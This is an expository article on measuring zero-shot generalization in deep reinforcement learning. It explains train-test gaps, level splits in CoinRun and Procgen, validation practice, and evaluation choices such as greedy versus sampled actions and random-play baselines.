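# Measuring zero-shot generalization in reinforcement learning: train-test gaps and absolute returns

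## What is measured when an agent meets environments it has not seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Zero-shot generalization is a trained agent's ability to do well in environments it has never encountered, without further training. Researchers measure it by the agent's score in new environments and by the difference between that score and its score in its training environments.

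*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game built to measure generalization. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. At every time step, the agent controlling the character receives the current screen image and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given an observation. In deep reinforcement learning, that rule is a neural network. One attempt at a level is an episode, which ends when the character dies, takes the coin or has used up 1,000 time steps. The reward is a number that the game passes to the agent after each step. In CoinRun, only taking the coin gives a reward, which is always the same positive amount. The return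 is the sum of the rewards in an episode. If the coin's reward is 1, the return of an episode is either 1 or 0, and the mean return over many episodes is the share of them in which the agent reached the coin.

A generator builds each level from a number, the level seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. There are $2^{32}$ seeds, so an experimenter can train an agent on a few hundred levels and test it on levels it has never played. For years, experimenters did not usually test agents this way.

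### Testing on the training environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented an interface between learning programs and Atari 2600 games that became one of the field's main testbeds. Researchers trained an agent on a game such as Space Invaders and reported its score on that same game. Evaluation worked the same way in continuous control, where agents learn to move jointed bodies in physics simulators such as MuJoCo. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes evaluation by training return as standard practice there.

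*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that one traditional goal of reinforcement learning is an agent that keeps improving as it gathers experience, which makes performance during training the natural thing to report. The paper recommends reporting the average score over the last episodes of training. To avoid tuning an algorithm to particular games, the creators of the Atari testbed had chosen its settings on a few training games and then run it on the remaining games. Later researchers applied this split inconsistently. Even with the split, the agent still learned each test game by playing it, so the experiment measured how well an algorithm learns but not how well a trained policy performs in environments it has not seen.

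Atari games were also a weak test because every game in the original testbed began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with an algorithm they called the Brute, which records everything it has tried and mostly replays the best sequence it has found. In Space Invaders the Brute averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for DQN, a well-known deep learning agent. They then made the game slightly unpredictable by giving each step a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent had just chosen. The Brute's score fell to 148 points, while DQN scored 687.

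These "sticky actions" expose an agent that has memorized a string of button presses. They are much less effective at exposing one that can handle small disturbances, but only on levels it knows. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on generated mazes. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the agents had a high capacity to memorize specific mazes, and sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to prevent this. Detecting this kind of memorization requires testing the agent on levels it has not played.

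Several groups tested agents on unseen environments in 2018. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a single hand-designed level of a dungeon game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The agents averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points on that level, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the four other hand-designed levels. On three of those four, they did worse than a player choosing actions at random. Agents trained on four levels at once scored high on all four but only 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth.

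In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) argued that a simulator is a fixed program whose only source of variety is often the initial random seed, so with enough training an agent exhausts that variety and memorization becomes almost inevitable. In one experiment, a simulated MuJoCo arm had to throw a ball into a box, and the researchers multiplied the reward in randomly chosen regions of the state space by arbitrary factors that differed from seed to seed. Agents trained on one seed readily learned this meaningless reward. With 100 seeds, memorizing it was much harder, and the agents learned the real task instead. The number of seeds needed depends on the task. With the uncorrupted reward, five training seeds were enough for the agent to hit boxes in new positions, but when the researchers added four decoy boxes,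 agents still overfitted with 100 seeds.

Cobbe and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning made little use of the standard remedies for overfitting, presumably because those remedies bring no visible benefit when agents are tested in their training environments. Benchmarks with separate training and test levels soon followed. One used the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, but it had few training levels, and *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents struggled to generalize from them and progress was hard to measure. CoinRun's level generator removed this problem. Testing in the training environment was therefore an unexamined default only until about 2018. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still counts generalization itself among the field's open questions.

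### Levels as contexts

To compare results across CoinRun levels, mazes and throwing tasks, researchers need a common description, usually the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single environment by its possible states, the available actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, the reward for each step, and the distribution of starting states. The contextual version describes a family of such environments and adds a label, the context, that identifies each one. The context may change only between episodes.

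In CoinRun the context is the level seed. Elsewhere it can be a list of settings, such as the colours and camera angle in a robotics simulation, or something nobody generated. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the source of the definitions here, gives the example of medical treatment, where each patient is a context, with their own reactions to tests and drugs, and treating a new patient means generalizing to a new context. The context may influence everything except the set of available actions. The agent may or may not have access to it; a CoinRun agent receives the image of the level but not the seed. Chance events during play, such as sticky actions, are randomness within a level and not part of the context.

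In symbols, let $C$ be the set of all contexts and $p(c)$ the probability of drawing context $c$ at the start of an episode. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the whole family of environments, $\mathcal{M}_c$ for the single environment with context $c$, and $\pi$ for a policy. $R(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)$ is the return that the policy earns on that one level on average, over the chance events in the level and in the policy's own choices. The expected return on the family is then the average over levels:

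$$R(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[R(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\big].$$

If all levels are equally likely, the expected return is the mean of the per-level returns. A policy that always takes the coin on half of the levels and never on the other half has the same expected return as one that takes it half the time on every level.

The experimenter now chooses two subsets of $C$: the training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and the test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$. Restricting the family to a subset, written $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}$ or $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}$, means drawing only from that subset and rescaling the probabilities so that they again add up to one. The agent may play the training levels for a fixed number of steps or episodes. The objective is the return on the test levels:

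$$J(\pi) = R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

This quantity is the test return. Training return, $R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}})$, is not part of the objective and matters only as a means of improving test return. The definition also doesn't specify how the training and test sets relate to each other. Both can be random draws from the same generator, or the training levels can come from a simulator and the test levels from the physical world, which is usually a far harder problem.

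### What zero-shot forbids and allows

Kirk and colleagues define "zero-shot" evaluation as testing an agent without training it on the test levels or using any data from them. The ban on data is stricter than the ban on training because it also excludes methods that adjust the agent with observations from the test levels, even if the agent never practises there.

A zero-shot test still allows an agent to adapt while it plays. The objective is the return of a single episode, and the policy may base each action on everything that has happened in that episode so far. In RandomMazes, a companion game to CoinRun, the agent has to find the goal in a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells but observes only the 9 by 9 patch around its position. Exploring such a maze well takes memory, so Cobbe and colleagues gave their agents a recurrent network, a type of neural network that carries information forward from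 step to step. The test remains zero-shot if an agent walks into a dead end and avoids it for the rest of the episode, but not if the agent carries that knowledge into a second attempt at the same maze.

The number of attempts also separates zero-shot testing from transfer learning and from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to learn new tasks quickly. Jeen (2024) notes in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that typical setups for both let the agent adjust over several episodes in the test environment. An agent that did all its adjusting within the first episode would still meet the zero-shot conditions, regardless of what the method was called.

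In transfer with fine-tuning, the agent continues training in the test environment. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) used this approach in the Sonic benchmark, which they introduced in *Gotta Learn Fast*. They criticized the field's tendency to "train on the test set" and separated training from test levels, yet they allowed one million time steps of play on each test level, about eighteen and a half hours of game time. The score is the average over all episodes in that period, so it depends on how quickly the agent learns as well as how well it starts. They also trained one agent on all the training levels and tested it at intervals, with and without fine-tuning. Its zero-shot score hardly rose after the first few million steps of training, whereas its score after fine-tuning kept improving until roughly 50 million. Over that stretch, training helped the agent learn new levels but did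 little for its first attempt at them.

The name "zero-shot reinforcement learning" also causes confusion, because it often refers to a different problem, in which the agent typically learns from a stored dataset and must then pursue a new reward function at test time without practice. Jeen uses a thermostat to illustrate the difference. An agent trained to hold a building at 22 degrees and then told to hold it at 18 faces a new task in a familiar environment. If it has to hold a different building at 22 degrees, the task is the same but the physics have changed. The contextual framework can express both cases because the context may also determine the reward, although an agent usually needs some indication of a new goal. CoinRun varies the levels but keeps the reward rule fixed.

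### The gap and the test return

Kirk and colleagues define the train-test gap, which they call the generalization gap, as

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

Both terms refer to the same policy. A positive gap means that the agent earns less on the test levels than on the training levels. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the subtraction is reversed because it compares errors, which should be low, instead of returns, which should be high. Under the old Atari practice, the training and test levels were identical, so the gap was zero by definition, no matter how much the agent had memorized.

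Nobody can compute the exact expectations for a game like CoinRun, so in practice both terms are averages over a sample. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau gave an early version of this sample-based formula, which takes the mean return over episodes from $N$ training seeds and subtracts the mean return over episodes from a separate set of test seeds. They always used 100 test seeds. A reported gap therefore includes sampling error from both averages.

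Rearranging the definition gives

$$\text{test return} = \text{training return} - \text{gap}.$$

If an agent takes the coin on 90 percent of its training levels and on 70 percent of new ones, and a coin is worth 1, its training return is 0.9, its test return is 0.7 and its gap is 0.2. The test return equals the training return minus the gap by definition, so this identity holds for every policy but cannot be used to predict what a change in training will do. Researchers can raise the test return by increasing the training return while the gap stays constant, by shrinking the gap while the training return stays constant, or by combining the two. Kirk and colleagues observe that work unconcerned with generalization implicitly takes the first route and assumes that the gap will not change, while work on generalization usually tries to shrink the gap and may give up some training return to do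 so. This trade raises the test return only if the gap shrinks by more than the training return falls. If a new method halves the gap in the example to 0.1 and lowers the training return to 0.85, the test return rises to 0.75. If the method instead lowers the training return to 0.8, the test return stays at 0.7.

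## Choosing the training and test environments

The train-test gap and the test return both depend on which levels the experimenter puts into $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. For example, a CoinRun agent trained on 10,000 levels may do almost as well on new levels from the same generator as it did in training, but it may fail every time on levels with wider chasms than the generator produces. Researchers would call both experiments tests of generalization, so a score means little unless they report which levels they used for training and testing.

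### Levels built from a seed

A seed's number is unrelated to the features of the level it produces. Levels 7 and 8 are no more alike than levels 7 and 5,000, and an experimenter who wants more moving obstacles cannot specify that through the seed. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the number of training levels is the only meaningful choice with such a generator. An experimenter can train the agent on a single level, on a small set, or on all levels except a few held back for testing. The natural test set is the full distribution of levels, which a random sample of test levels approximates.

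Training on a single level gives the agent no evidence about what changes between levels, so its test return will almost certainly be low, and researchers can learn little about the algorithm from it. The survey found no benchmark with purely seed-generated levels that trains on only one. Researchers do use a single training environment when only the appearance changes at test time, for example to test whether a policy trained in one simulator works in real settings that look different.

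An agent trained on a small set of levels, often a few hundred, can do well in training by memorizing them, which shows up as a large gap between training and test returns. Comparing algorithms on the same small set shows which one generalizes best from limited variety.

An agent that trains on all levels except a few held out for testing rarely plays the same level twice and has little chance to memorize any. Researchers commonly use this split with MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, and with the NetHack Learning Environment, which is built on the dungeon game NetHack. The split mostly measures how well an algorithm optimizes, and it is a weak test of generalization because it only rules out memorization. A small train-test gap is expected here. Kirk and colleagues still want this split to become the default throughout reinforcement learning because it matches more real uses than testing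 an agent in its training environment.

### Procgen and the number of training levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games that uses small training sets. One game is a revised CoinRun. In others, the agent steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, eats smaller fish while avoiding larger ones, or crosses lanes of traffic and a river of floating logs. The generator varies the layout, the graphics, and the positions and timing of enemies. All 16 games have the same 15 actions and image size, so one training program can run on all of them, although it normally produces a separate agent for each game.

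Every game has an easy and a hard mode. The two modes use different level distributions, and levels within each mode still vary widely in difficulty.

| Mode | Training levels | Training steps | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 25 million | Full distribution |
| Hard | 500 | 200 million | Full distribution |

Hard mode takes about 24 hours of graphics-processor time per game, against about 3 in easy mode.

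The full distribution includes the training levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) samples test levels from the full distribution, whereas *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) removes the training levels first. The choice hardly affects the score when the game has far more levels than the training set. In a game with $2^{32}$ seeds, like the original CoinRun, the chance that a random test level is one of 200 training levels is about 1 in 21 million. In a game with only 1,000 levels, the choice would matter because those 200 would make up about a fifth of the test levels.

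The Procgen paper trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from each game for 200 million steps, then tested them on held-out levels. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update. Agents strongly overfitted to the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. The 500 training levels recommended for hard mode are near the point where agents begin to generalize. Hard mode therefore tests how well agents generalize from limited variety, and an algorithm that scores poorly on it might still do well with 20 times as many levels.

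The sweep also showed that, past a certain number of levels, training return in many games rose as the training set grew. This was unexpected because in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The Procgen paper attributes the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which an agent that generalizes within its training set can use what it learned on some levels to make progress on others. Adding levels can therefore raise both training and test return.

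The number of training levels has such a large effect that results from 200 and 500 levels are not comparable, even in the same game. Kirk and colleagues recommend testing algorithms on training sets of several sizes, which shows how many levels each algorithm needs to reach a given test return. This takes more compute, because each size requires training new agents.

Procgen's creators also reproduced the old Atari arrangement in their own games. Each episode began on the same first level, completing a level led to the next in a fixed sequence, and any failure ended the episode. Agents rarely got beyond the 20th level. In most games they became competent on the first several levels, and their training scores suggested steady progress. When the researchers then drew the sequence of levels at random, scores fell sharply, which showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game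 in general. This experiment does not separate the effect of a fixed order from the effect of seeing very few levels. Since agents in the sweep overfitted even to 100 levels in random order, about 20 would probably have been too few in any order.

### Environments with adjustable factors

In some environments, the experimenter can directly set properties such as the friction of the floor, the number of enemies or the colour of the walls. For each property, the experimenter decides whether the agent trains on one value, a few or the whole range, and whether the test values lie inside or outside that range.

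Kirk and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with friction and gravity. In some training levels, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in the others, gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The agent therefore trains with low friction and with low gravity, but never with both at once.

| Friction | Gravity | What a test level with these values measures |
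|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation: the pair lies within the training range |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Combinatorial interpolation: each value occurred in training, but never together |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation: friction is lower than in any training level |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both factors |

If an agent earns a high return at (0.7, 1) and a low one at (0.8, 0.8), it can handle each change alone but has not learned how they combine. Training levels that varied friction and gravity together would have made the combination easier to learn.

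Unlike friction, colour has no order. Suppose the agent trains on red floors with any friction and on blue floors only with high friction. A low-friction blue floor is then a new combination, while a green floor requires extrapolation because no colour counts as lying between red and blue. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be easiest, followed by new combinations involving an unordered factor, extrapolation along an ordered factor, and extrapolation to a new value of an unordered factor. They see no reason why a standard agent should act correctly on values completely unlike those in training. They think extrapolation requires something more, such as experience from related environments, built-in assumptions about how the levels vary, or adaptation during the episode.

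Seeds alone are not enough to make these distinctions. A new Procgen level may rearrange familiar parts or contain a combination the agent has never seen, and nobody can tell which without labelling the levels or analysing the generator. If an agent fails on 30 percent of test levels, researchers cannot tell from the score whether unfamiliar graphics or unfamiliar layouts caused the failures. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue that purely seed-generated benchmarks are poorly suited to studying particular kinds of generalization.

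Procedural generators are often the only practical way to produce thousands of different layouts, and 21 of the 55 environments in one survey use them. The survey recommends environments that combine generated content with factors researchers can adjust. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its layouts but lets researchers control the visual features. In MiniHack, a toolkit built on NetHack, researchers can specify a level in as much detail as they like and have the generator fill in the rest. With this control, they can report a separate test return for each kind of change. However, results are harder to compare between papers when researchers choose their own train-test splits, because small differences in the split can favour one method over another. Researchers who design their own split need to state it exactly and rerun earlier methods on it.

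### How a split goes wrong

Selecting an agent by its test return can inflate its reported score, even if it never trained on the test levels. Results in deep reinforcement learning depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings that the experimenter fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Suppose a researcher tries ten configurations and keeps the one with the highest test return. If all ten have a true test return of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest measured return will average about 0.75, and the researcher will report an improvement that does not exist. Picking the best of many checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) by test return has the same effect.

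A third set of levels, the validation set, keeps the test levels out of tuning. The researcher uses it to choose between settings and checkpoints, and runs the test levels only after those choices are final. A level generator can supply all three sets with almost no extra work. For example, seeds 0 to 199 can serve for training, 200 to 1,199 for validation and later ones for testing. A researcher who suspects that someone tuned an agent on its test levels can run it on new levels from the same generator and see whether the score drops.

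Choosing hyperparameters by test return can inflate the reported score, especially when many settings are compared and their scores vary widely. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) lists test results for five values of one hyperparameter in Procgen's maze game, where the maximum return is 10. Four of the five mean returns were between 8.2 and 8.3 and the other was 7.9, so choosing by test return would have raised the reported score very little. A search over dozens of combinations with noisier scores could raise it much more.

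Validation is harder when the test levels come from a different process than the training levels. Validation levels from the training process may favour hyperparameters that do badly on the test levels. If the validation levels come from the test process instead, the experimenter learns something about the shift before the test, even if the agent does not. A paper needs to state which process it used, because validating on the test process makes the result weaker evidence that the agent can handle an unknown shift.

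A difference in difficulty between the training and test levels can produce a gap unrelated to memorization. An agent that has learned the game well will still score lower on the test levels if they are harder, while an agent that relies heavily on memory may show no gap if they are easier. Levels drawn at random from one generator are equally difficult on average, though small samples can differ by chance. A simple check is to train another agent on a separate set of levels and run it on both the training and test levels of the experiment. This agent has memorized neither set, so a clear difference between its two scores suggests that the sets differ in difficulty.

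A program that places walls at random in a grid will sometimes seal off the goal, and Kirk and colleagues note that it will also produce trivially easy mazes. Impossible levels lower both training and test returns, and can shrink the gap between them. If a tenth of the levels in CoinRun had no route to the coin, and the coin were worth 1, the highest possible mean return would be 0.9. An agent with success rates of 0.9 on solvable training levels and 0.7 on solvable test levels would score 0.81 and 0.63, a gap of 0.18 instead of 0.20. The typical symptom is a ceiling that no agent gets past, however long it trains. In a maze, a path-finding program can check whether a route to the goal exists. Procgen's creators could not guarantee that every level is solvable, but they believe that more than 99 percent are in each game.

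With too few training levels, the train-test gap is large and narrows as the experimenter adds more. Having too few test levels is harder to notice because the score alone doesn't show how imprecise it is. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained CoinRun agents on up to 10,000 levels and tested them on 20. If an agent can solve 70 percent of all levels, its success rate on a random sample of 20 has a standard error of about 0.10, so results of 50 percent and 90 percent are both plausible. With 1,000 test levels, the standard error falls to about 0.014. Repeating the same 20 levels averages out the randomness within each level but doesn't make the sample more representative.

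### Hidden games in the NeurIPS 2020 competition

Testing on new levels does not show whether researchers have tuned an algorithm to the games themselves. All 16 Procgen games are public, so anyone can adjust a method until it does well on them. The Procgen competition at NeurIPS 2020 addressed this by adding four games that entrants never saw. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes how the competition worked.

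Entrants submitted code and could not include trained networks. The organizers ran the code on each game, hidden or public, for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on one graphics processor. For the generalization track, the code could train on 200 levels per game, and the organizers tested the trained agent on 1,000 randomly sampled levels. A separate track for sample efficiency, meaning how much an agent learns from a fixed number of steps, had no limit on the number of training levels.

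The competition tested both policies and training algorithms. Within each game, the 1,000 levels tested how well a policy played levels it had not seen. The hidden games tested the training algorithm, since each game got its own newly trained agent and no policy had to play more than one game. This design returns to the old Atari practice of choosing settings on a few games and running the algorithm on the rest, but it enforces the separation between the two sets of games and adds unseen levels within each game. A good result on the hidden games shows that an entry's training procedure carried over to them, but does not show that its agents could play any other game.

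The hidden games counted for half of the score in the second round, which had six public and four hidden games. In the final evaluation, the organizers weighted all 20 games equally, so the hidden ones contributed only a fifth, and tuning to the public games could still raise the score. The final score was also the best of three trials, which favours entries whose results vary between trials.

The ranking depended strongly on the number of training levels. On a normalized scale from roughly 0 to 1, the winning team scored 0.77 with unlimited levels and 0.61 with 200, while the organizers' PPO baseline scored 0.37 and 0.20. The team that came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200. Another team rose from seventh to second, helped by careful tuning and L2 regularization, a standard way to reduce overfitting by penalizing large network weights. Teams could enter different code in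 the two tracks, so not all of these changes in rank come from running the same program with fewer levels. They still suggest that how quickly a program learns from unlimited levels is a poor guide to how well it performs when training levels are limited.

### Measuring controlled shifts

Recent experiments change one part of an environment at a time, which makes a drop in return easier to interpret. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes HackAtari, a tool that modifies Atari games by altering values in the console's memory while the game runs. It offers more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. Most of them simplify the game, so a human player should do at least as well as before. If an agent scores lower on an easier version, the drop can't be due to added difficulty, and the agent probably relied on a shortcut that the change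 removed. This reasoning requires that the variation really is easier, which experimenters can check by having people play both versions.

HackAtari's variations differ in kind, with no common scale for how far each lies from the original. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, built such a scale. They reprogrammed simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, small enough to list every state and the probability of every transition, and added random noise to those probabilities. If $p_{ij}$ is the original probability that a given action leads from state $i$ to state $j$, and $|S|$ is the number of states, the new probability is

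$$p'_{ij} = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}}.$$

Each $\delta_{ij}$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0, redrawn before every game. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one again, and the factor $|S|$ keeps the noise from outweighing the legal moves when there are many states. The standard deviation of the noise, 0.1 or 0.5 in the main experiments, measures the distance from the original game. The noise allows transitions that were impossible before, such as a ghost jumping to a square it could not normally reach.

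The researchers then compared agents trained in the noise-free game with agents trained under the same noise as in the test. Across 60 variants of the three games, the agents from the noise-free game scored higher in the noisy one in many cases. They tended to lose this advantage when the two kinds of agent had explored different combinations of states and actions during training. A similar effect appeared with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that teleport. The main experiments trained tabular agents, which store a separate value for every state and action instead of using a neural network, for only 1,000 episodes, so the result may not carry over to large networks with long training. But it shows that training directly on the test environment does not necessarily produce the highest score attainable there, and that a test environment further from the training environment is not necessarily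 harder for an agent.

A numerical scale also allows researchers to plot return against the size of the shift instead of averaging over all test levels. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, did this for agents that trained on essentially one setting of an environment. In one task the agent swings a pendulum to a target position, and the test varies gravity, mass, length and the target. Their method uses the equations of motion to estimate what would have happened in nearby settings. If an action in training context $c_0$ led to state $s'$, the method adds an artificial training example for context $c$ with the next state

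$$\bar{s}' = s' + \frac{\partial T}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0),$$

where $T$ is the function that gives the next state, and it corrects the reward in a similar way. For sufficiently smooth environments and policies, the researchers prove that the resulting error in the predicted return grows at most with the square of the distance from $c_0$, so doubling the shift can quadruple the error.

One study compared a training method with ordinary training and with domain randomization, which trains the agent on real samples from nearby settings. In a pendulum task, the method and domain randomization both consistently beat ordinary training. In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run at a specified speed. Agents trained with the method or with domain randomization did nearly as well at target speeds between 0 and 2 as at the training speed, while ordinarily trained agents began to do worse. Above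 2.6, ordinary training did best, which an average over all speeds would have hidden.

Training on one context here also tests something different from training on one Procgen level. Chapman and colleagues assume that the agent knows its context and that the derivatives of the physics and the reward are available, and their data-generating method requires deterministic transitions. In Procgen's CoinRun, the agent sees neither the level's seed nor any equation relating one level to the next.

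## Running the evaluation: checkpoint, action rule and random floor

Besides the choice of levels, an agent's return depends on which version of the network plays, how it turns probabilities into actions, and how many episodes it plays on which of those levels. Researchers often leave these choices to their software's defaults. Keshari (2026) tested several of them on Procgen in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* In one game, the same trained networks scored either five times or only half as much as random play, depending on a single setting.

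### Which version of the policy

Many programs track training progress with a running average, the mean return of the most recent episodes. Because the policy keeps changing while those episodes accumulate, the average mixes results from several versions and may not match the performance of any of them. If an agent's success rate climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 over the last 100 episodes, the running average over those episodes is about 0.6, although the current policy's success rate is 0.7. If the policy has just got worse, the average overstates its performance.

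The alternative is to save a checkpoint and run it for a set number of episodes without further updates. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) ran such evaluations at intervals during training and collected 2,500 episodes.

The experimenter must decide which checkpoint to report, because the last policy is not always the best one. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) describe three rules that common software libraries apply, often without the user noticing. One library returns the last policy by default, others keep the policy with the highest running average during training, and a third option keeps the policy that scores best in separate validation episodes. The researchers trained PPO agents on seven continuous-control tasks, with 30 runs per task, and estimated each policy's true return from 500 starting states. They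 found that common practice could select policies considerably worse than the best one from the same run. They recommend selecting by validation, with a limit on the computation it uses. Their agents trained and tested on the same task, so the study does not show which rule works best for new levels. In a generalization experiment, the validation episodes should come from the validation levels.

### Sampled and greedy actions

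A PPO policy assigns a probability to each of Procgen's 15 actions. During training the agent samples from these probabilities, which lets it explore. At test time it can keep sampling or act greedily, always taking the most probable action.

If one action has a probability of 0.98, the greedy and sampling rules almost always agree. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) found similar results with both rules for an agent that schedules jobs on machines, and attributed this partly to one action dominating after enough training. But suppose that for some image the policy gives 0.30 to moving left, 0.28 to moving right and the rest to other actions. A greedy agent moves left every time it sees that image, while a sampling agent does so 30 percent of the time. The two agents share a network but follow different policies, and either can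 earn the higher return.

Sampling actions evaluates the policy that PPO trained, but this doesn't hold for every algorithm. DQN learns to estimate the return from each action, and its trained policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so greedy evaluation is the natural choice for DQN.

### Episodes and level draws

The number of episodes limits the precision of a score. In heist, a Procgen game in which the agent searches a maze for keys and steals a gem, the return on each level is either 10 or 0. If an agent succeeds 30 percent of the time, the mean of 128 independent episodes has a standard error of about 0.41 points. With 384 episodes, the standard error is about 0.23.

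The way a program counts episodes can also bias the score. Evaluation programs usually run many copies of a game at once, and one that stops as soon as 128 episodes have finished will include too many short ones. This lowers the score in games where failure comes quickly. Keshari avoided this by counting the same number of episodes from each copy.

The experimenter specifies the allowed levels, and the program draws from them. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a common Procgen setup, in which agents train on levels 0 to 199 and are tested on an endless stream of levels from 200 onwards. Unless the experimenter also seeds the random generator that draws the levels, a second evaluation of the same checkpoint will use different ones. Even with a fixed test set of 100 levels, if each of 128 episodes picks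 a level independently at random, about 28 levels never come up, and another draw leaves out a different group.

Keshari evaluated two network designs on heist with three different draws. Individual draws gave p-values between 0.028 and 0.27 for the difference in held-out return between the designs. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the designs were equally good, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. One draw could therefore have supported a claim that another would not, even with the same networks. To address this, Keshari seeds each draw and averages over all three.

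### The random floor

In heist, an agent that acts at random completes about 32 percent of levels, so a held-out return of 3, which means that a trained agent completes 30 percent of levels it has never seen, is not evidence of skill. Keshari calls the random agent's return the random floor, and measures it by running a policy that gives all 15 actions equal probability, on the same levels and with the same evaluation code as the trained agent.

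Measuring the floor on both the training and the held-out levels also gives a partial check on whether the two sets differ in difficulty. A random policy has learned nothing, so any difference between its two returns comes from the levels or from chance. In Keshari's heist experiments, the floor was 3.54 on training levels and 3.15 on held-out levels. The difference of 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.34, so it may be due to chance, but it is large enough to matter when the agent's train-test gap is only one or two points.

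An agent can beat the random floor without responding to anything on the screen. Procgen's creators compare games on a scale whose low end is a stricter reference, the score of a policy trained with the image hidden. In easy CoinRun that reference is 5, while the random floor is 3.28. Trumpp and colleagues describe Procgen's reference values as a random agent's scores, but the measured floor contradicts this.

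### Two scores from the same networks

Keshari trained PPO agents for 8 million steps on each of eight Procgen games, in easy mode with 200 training levels. Each game had six runs, three for each of two network designs. One was IMPALA, the standard image network for Procgen, and the other, labelled FPN, also combined image features from several scales. The final checkpoint of every run played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on a set of 100 held-out levels, first with sampled and then with greedy actions. The random policy played the same level draws.

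| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

These are mean returns on held-out levels. In miner, a robot digs through dirt to collect diamonds and reach an exit. The agents scored about five times the random floor with sampled actions, and all six runs were above it. The same six networks all fell below the floor when they took greedy actions, so a researcher who ran only the greedy evaluation would have concluded that training had failed.

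Sampling also did better in CoinRun and heist. Greedy actions scored higher in all six runs of fruitbot, where a robot collects fruit while steering through gaps in walls, and in five of six runs of bossfight. The differences in the other three games were within the noise. Because the better action rule varies by game, researchers cannot use a correction factor to convert a sampled score into a greedy one.

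Keshari corrected for multiple tests because testing eight games gives eight chances of a false positive. After the correction, the sampled policies scored significantly above the random floor in five games, namely starpilot, fruitbot, CoinRun, miner and dodgeball. Bigfish and bossfight also averaged above the floor, but their scores varied so much between the two network designs that six runs were too few to tell whether the difference was real. In heist, the sampled policy was indistinguishable from random play.

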